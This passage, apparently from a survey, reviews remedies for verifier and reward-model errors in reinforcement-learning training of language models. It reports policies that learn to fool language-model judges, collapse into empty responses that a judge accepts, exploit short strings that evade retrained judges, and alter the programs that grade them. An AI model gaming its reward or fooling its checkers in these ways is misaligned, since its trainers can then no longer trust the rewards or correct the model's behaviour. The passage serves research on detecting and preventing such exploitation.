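Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half the reference answers replaced by the policy's own mistakes. They gave the method the true noise rates, which it would not have in practice. They also tried four other modified versions of GRPO. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on all benchmarks at once, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below training on clean data.

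The forward correction also failed on real labelling errors. Zhu and Kang manually checked 600 problems from a dataset of database queries and found errors in 372. Policies trained on the original labels with the forward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on the repaired labels. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model did clearly worse with the correction than with ordinary GRPO on the same faulty labels. Repairing the labels worked for all five models they tested, which had 32 to 685 billion parameters.

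### A second check for rejected answers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones, so a second verifier can focus on the rejected answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to do this. Given the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer, the model classifies the rejection as correct or mistaken.

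The rule had deprived the policy of useful signal by rejecting responses. Early in training, it marked every response wrong for 50% of the problems, but that share fell to 35% when language models rechecked the responses.

The table shows how many points TinyV added for two policies compared with the rule alone.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
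| MATH | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for one policy and 1.6 for the other. The training problems were also ones on which the rule had rejected correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary training set. But TinyV added only 6% overhead to training, so even a small gain is worthwhile.

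Huang and colleagues combined a rule with an untrained model judge. Training with this hybrid took 25.7% longer but raised mathematics scores by 2.3 points. On general science questions, where the rule recognised only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid's lead was 3.6 points.

A second check gives every wrong answer another chance to earn a reward. *Checking the Checkers* notes that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. That rate matters because Huang and colleagues' policy learned to fool the fine-tuned judge that served as a second check. False negatives from a rule mostly delay learning, so a second check can replace a fairly safe error with one that the policy can exploit.

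### Reward models that reason before scoring

Reasoning makes reward models more accurate on fixed responses, and it can also help them guide a policy that isn't being trained. She et al. had Qwen2.5-7B write eight candidates for each step of a solution, then chose among them with R-PRM, their process reward model, which analyses each step. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 49.4%, compared with 43.8% using a reward model that learned from the same human labels but scores steps directly. Taking the most common answer from eight complete solutions gave 48.0%, only 1.4 points less than R-PRM.

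Using scores only to choose steps is a milder test than training on them, because a policy that never learns from the scores can't adapt to their errors. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the policies trained with reasoning judges fooled even the "gold-standard" judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that these policies' outputs won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark scored by a language model.

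This result suggests that a stronger judge may not be a complete remedy. The policy had learned to write responses that get high scores from several judges, including one it never trained against. On a task with known answers, an exact check would expose undeserved scores, but the tasks that most need a learned reward model usually have no such check.

Restricting a flawed scorer's role in training can also reduce the damage it does. Agrawal and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied the reward. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they avoided this by using the model's scores only when every response to a problem failed the answer check. The scores then provide some signal on hard problems but can never rank a wrong solution above a correct one.

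### Retraining the scorer

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses diverge from those the reward model was trained on. The obvious fix is to label some of the new responses and retrain the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues described repeating this process for InstructGPT in 2022, although most of their comparisons came from earlier supervised policies. DeepSeek cited the extra computation and complexity of retraining as a reason to avoid learned rewards for reasoning.

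Razin and colleagues' comparison of chat reward models offers some indirect support for retraining, since adding the policy's own responses to the reward model's training data led to a better policy. But those responses came from the policy before reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how well repeated retraining would keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a more direct test by Li and colleagues, who used a language model judge to give right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics. In 5 of 10 runs, the policy collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Li and colleagues then searched for short strings that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. After this retraining, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. Across two datasets, the retrained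 judge prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused.

This is strong evidence that retraining can stop a known exploit, but a new search found strings that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. A policy might also find them if it were stronger or trained for longer. Retraining on the policy's own responses would catch exploits that a search misses, but only after the policy has begun to use them, and only if the labeler isn't fooled too.

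### Ensembles

A reward model ensemble scores each response with several models and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose three models give a tidy but wrong solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and a correct one 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The average scores are close, at 0.67 and 0.73, but the minimums are 0.3 and 0.7, so a cautious rule that compares minimums favours the correct solution by a wider margin. El Mansouri and colleagues cite Reward-Robust RLHF, a 2024 method by Yan and colleagues that uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty in this way.

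Ensembles work best if their members make different mistakes. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a student project by Budianu and Bejar on an arithmetic puzzle, considers rewarding a response only when two judges accept it. If each judge independently accepts 20% of wrong responses, both accept only 4%. But this rule also produces more false negatives. If each judge independently rejects 20% of correct responses, the pair rejects 36%.

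Real judges are far from independent. One study in *Checking the Checkers* found that nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent votes, and that more careful ways of combining their verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A method from another study beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two phrases known to fool judges. Neither study trained a policy on the combined verdicts, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit them. If every member of an ensemble learned from similar preferences, they may all overrate the same tidy wrong solution, and taking the lowest score won't reveal the error.

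### The KL penalty and early stopping

InstructGPT's training included a KL penalty in 2022, but later that year Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had little benefit over stopping training earlier. Evidence about these two methods on reasoning tasks is limited. *Checking the Checkers* lists ten families of remedies for verifier errors, but they don't include the standard KL penalty or early stopping.

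The survey suggests that the KL penalty may explain part of the losses in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, because it makes the policy settle at an accuracy that depends on $J$. But their penalty was probably too weak to cause these losses. At the highest noise level, the average reward was 0.1 higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones, and $\beta$ was 0.01. The optimal policy would then multiply the odds of a correct solution by $e^{0.1/0.01} \approx 22{,}000$, raising accuracy from 20% to over 99.9%. Slow, noisy learning over a limited number of steps is a more likely cause.

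Early stopping can preserve real gains if someone notices when the policy starts to get worse. Cheng and colleagues' policy learned well from a process reward model until about step 270, but only a separate answer check showed when to stop. Stopping early doesn't help if the reward was never useful. Zhu and Kang trained a policy with random reference answers and stopped after two epochs because trial runs had collapsed, but it still performed worse than the untrained model.

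Exploitation is also hard to detect without a trusted check. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a language model detector scored 0.63 out of 1 at recognising artificial examples of reward hacking in code when it compared ten attempts at once, and 0.45 otherwise. An auditing agent did better in Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted judge biases, flagging all six runs in which the policy exploited the bias. When the policy can alter the program that grades it, early attempts at cheating may fail and stop before a later one succeeds, so a period without cheating doesn't show that training can safely continue.

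### Matching remedies to errors

The right remedy depends on whether an error adds noise, pushes the policy in a fixed direction, or gives it something to exploit.

| Error | What helped in training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, which weaken the signal and add variance | Backward and forward corrections | They add no information about which responses are correct |
| A fixed bias against some correct answers | A second check of rejected answers | The second checker can accept wrong answers |
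| A fixed bias from wrong reference answers | Repairing the answers | Somebody has to find the errors |
| Exploitable false positives | Retraining the judge, or using a correct checker on some steps | The policy may find new exploits or keep using the old trigger |

*Checking the Checkers* found no remedy shown to handle random errors, systematic errors and exploitable false positives together. Only seven of the studies it covered tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

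Combining remedies may not solve this, because a remedy for one error can make another worse. At the outcome model's error rates, the backward correction would raise the reward for an exploited wrong solution from 1 to 1.70. A second check of rejected answers would give the policy another checker to exploit.
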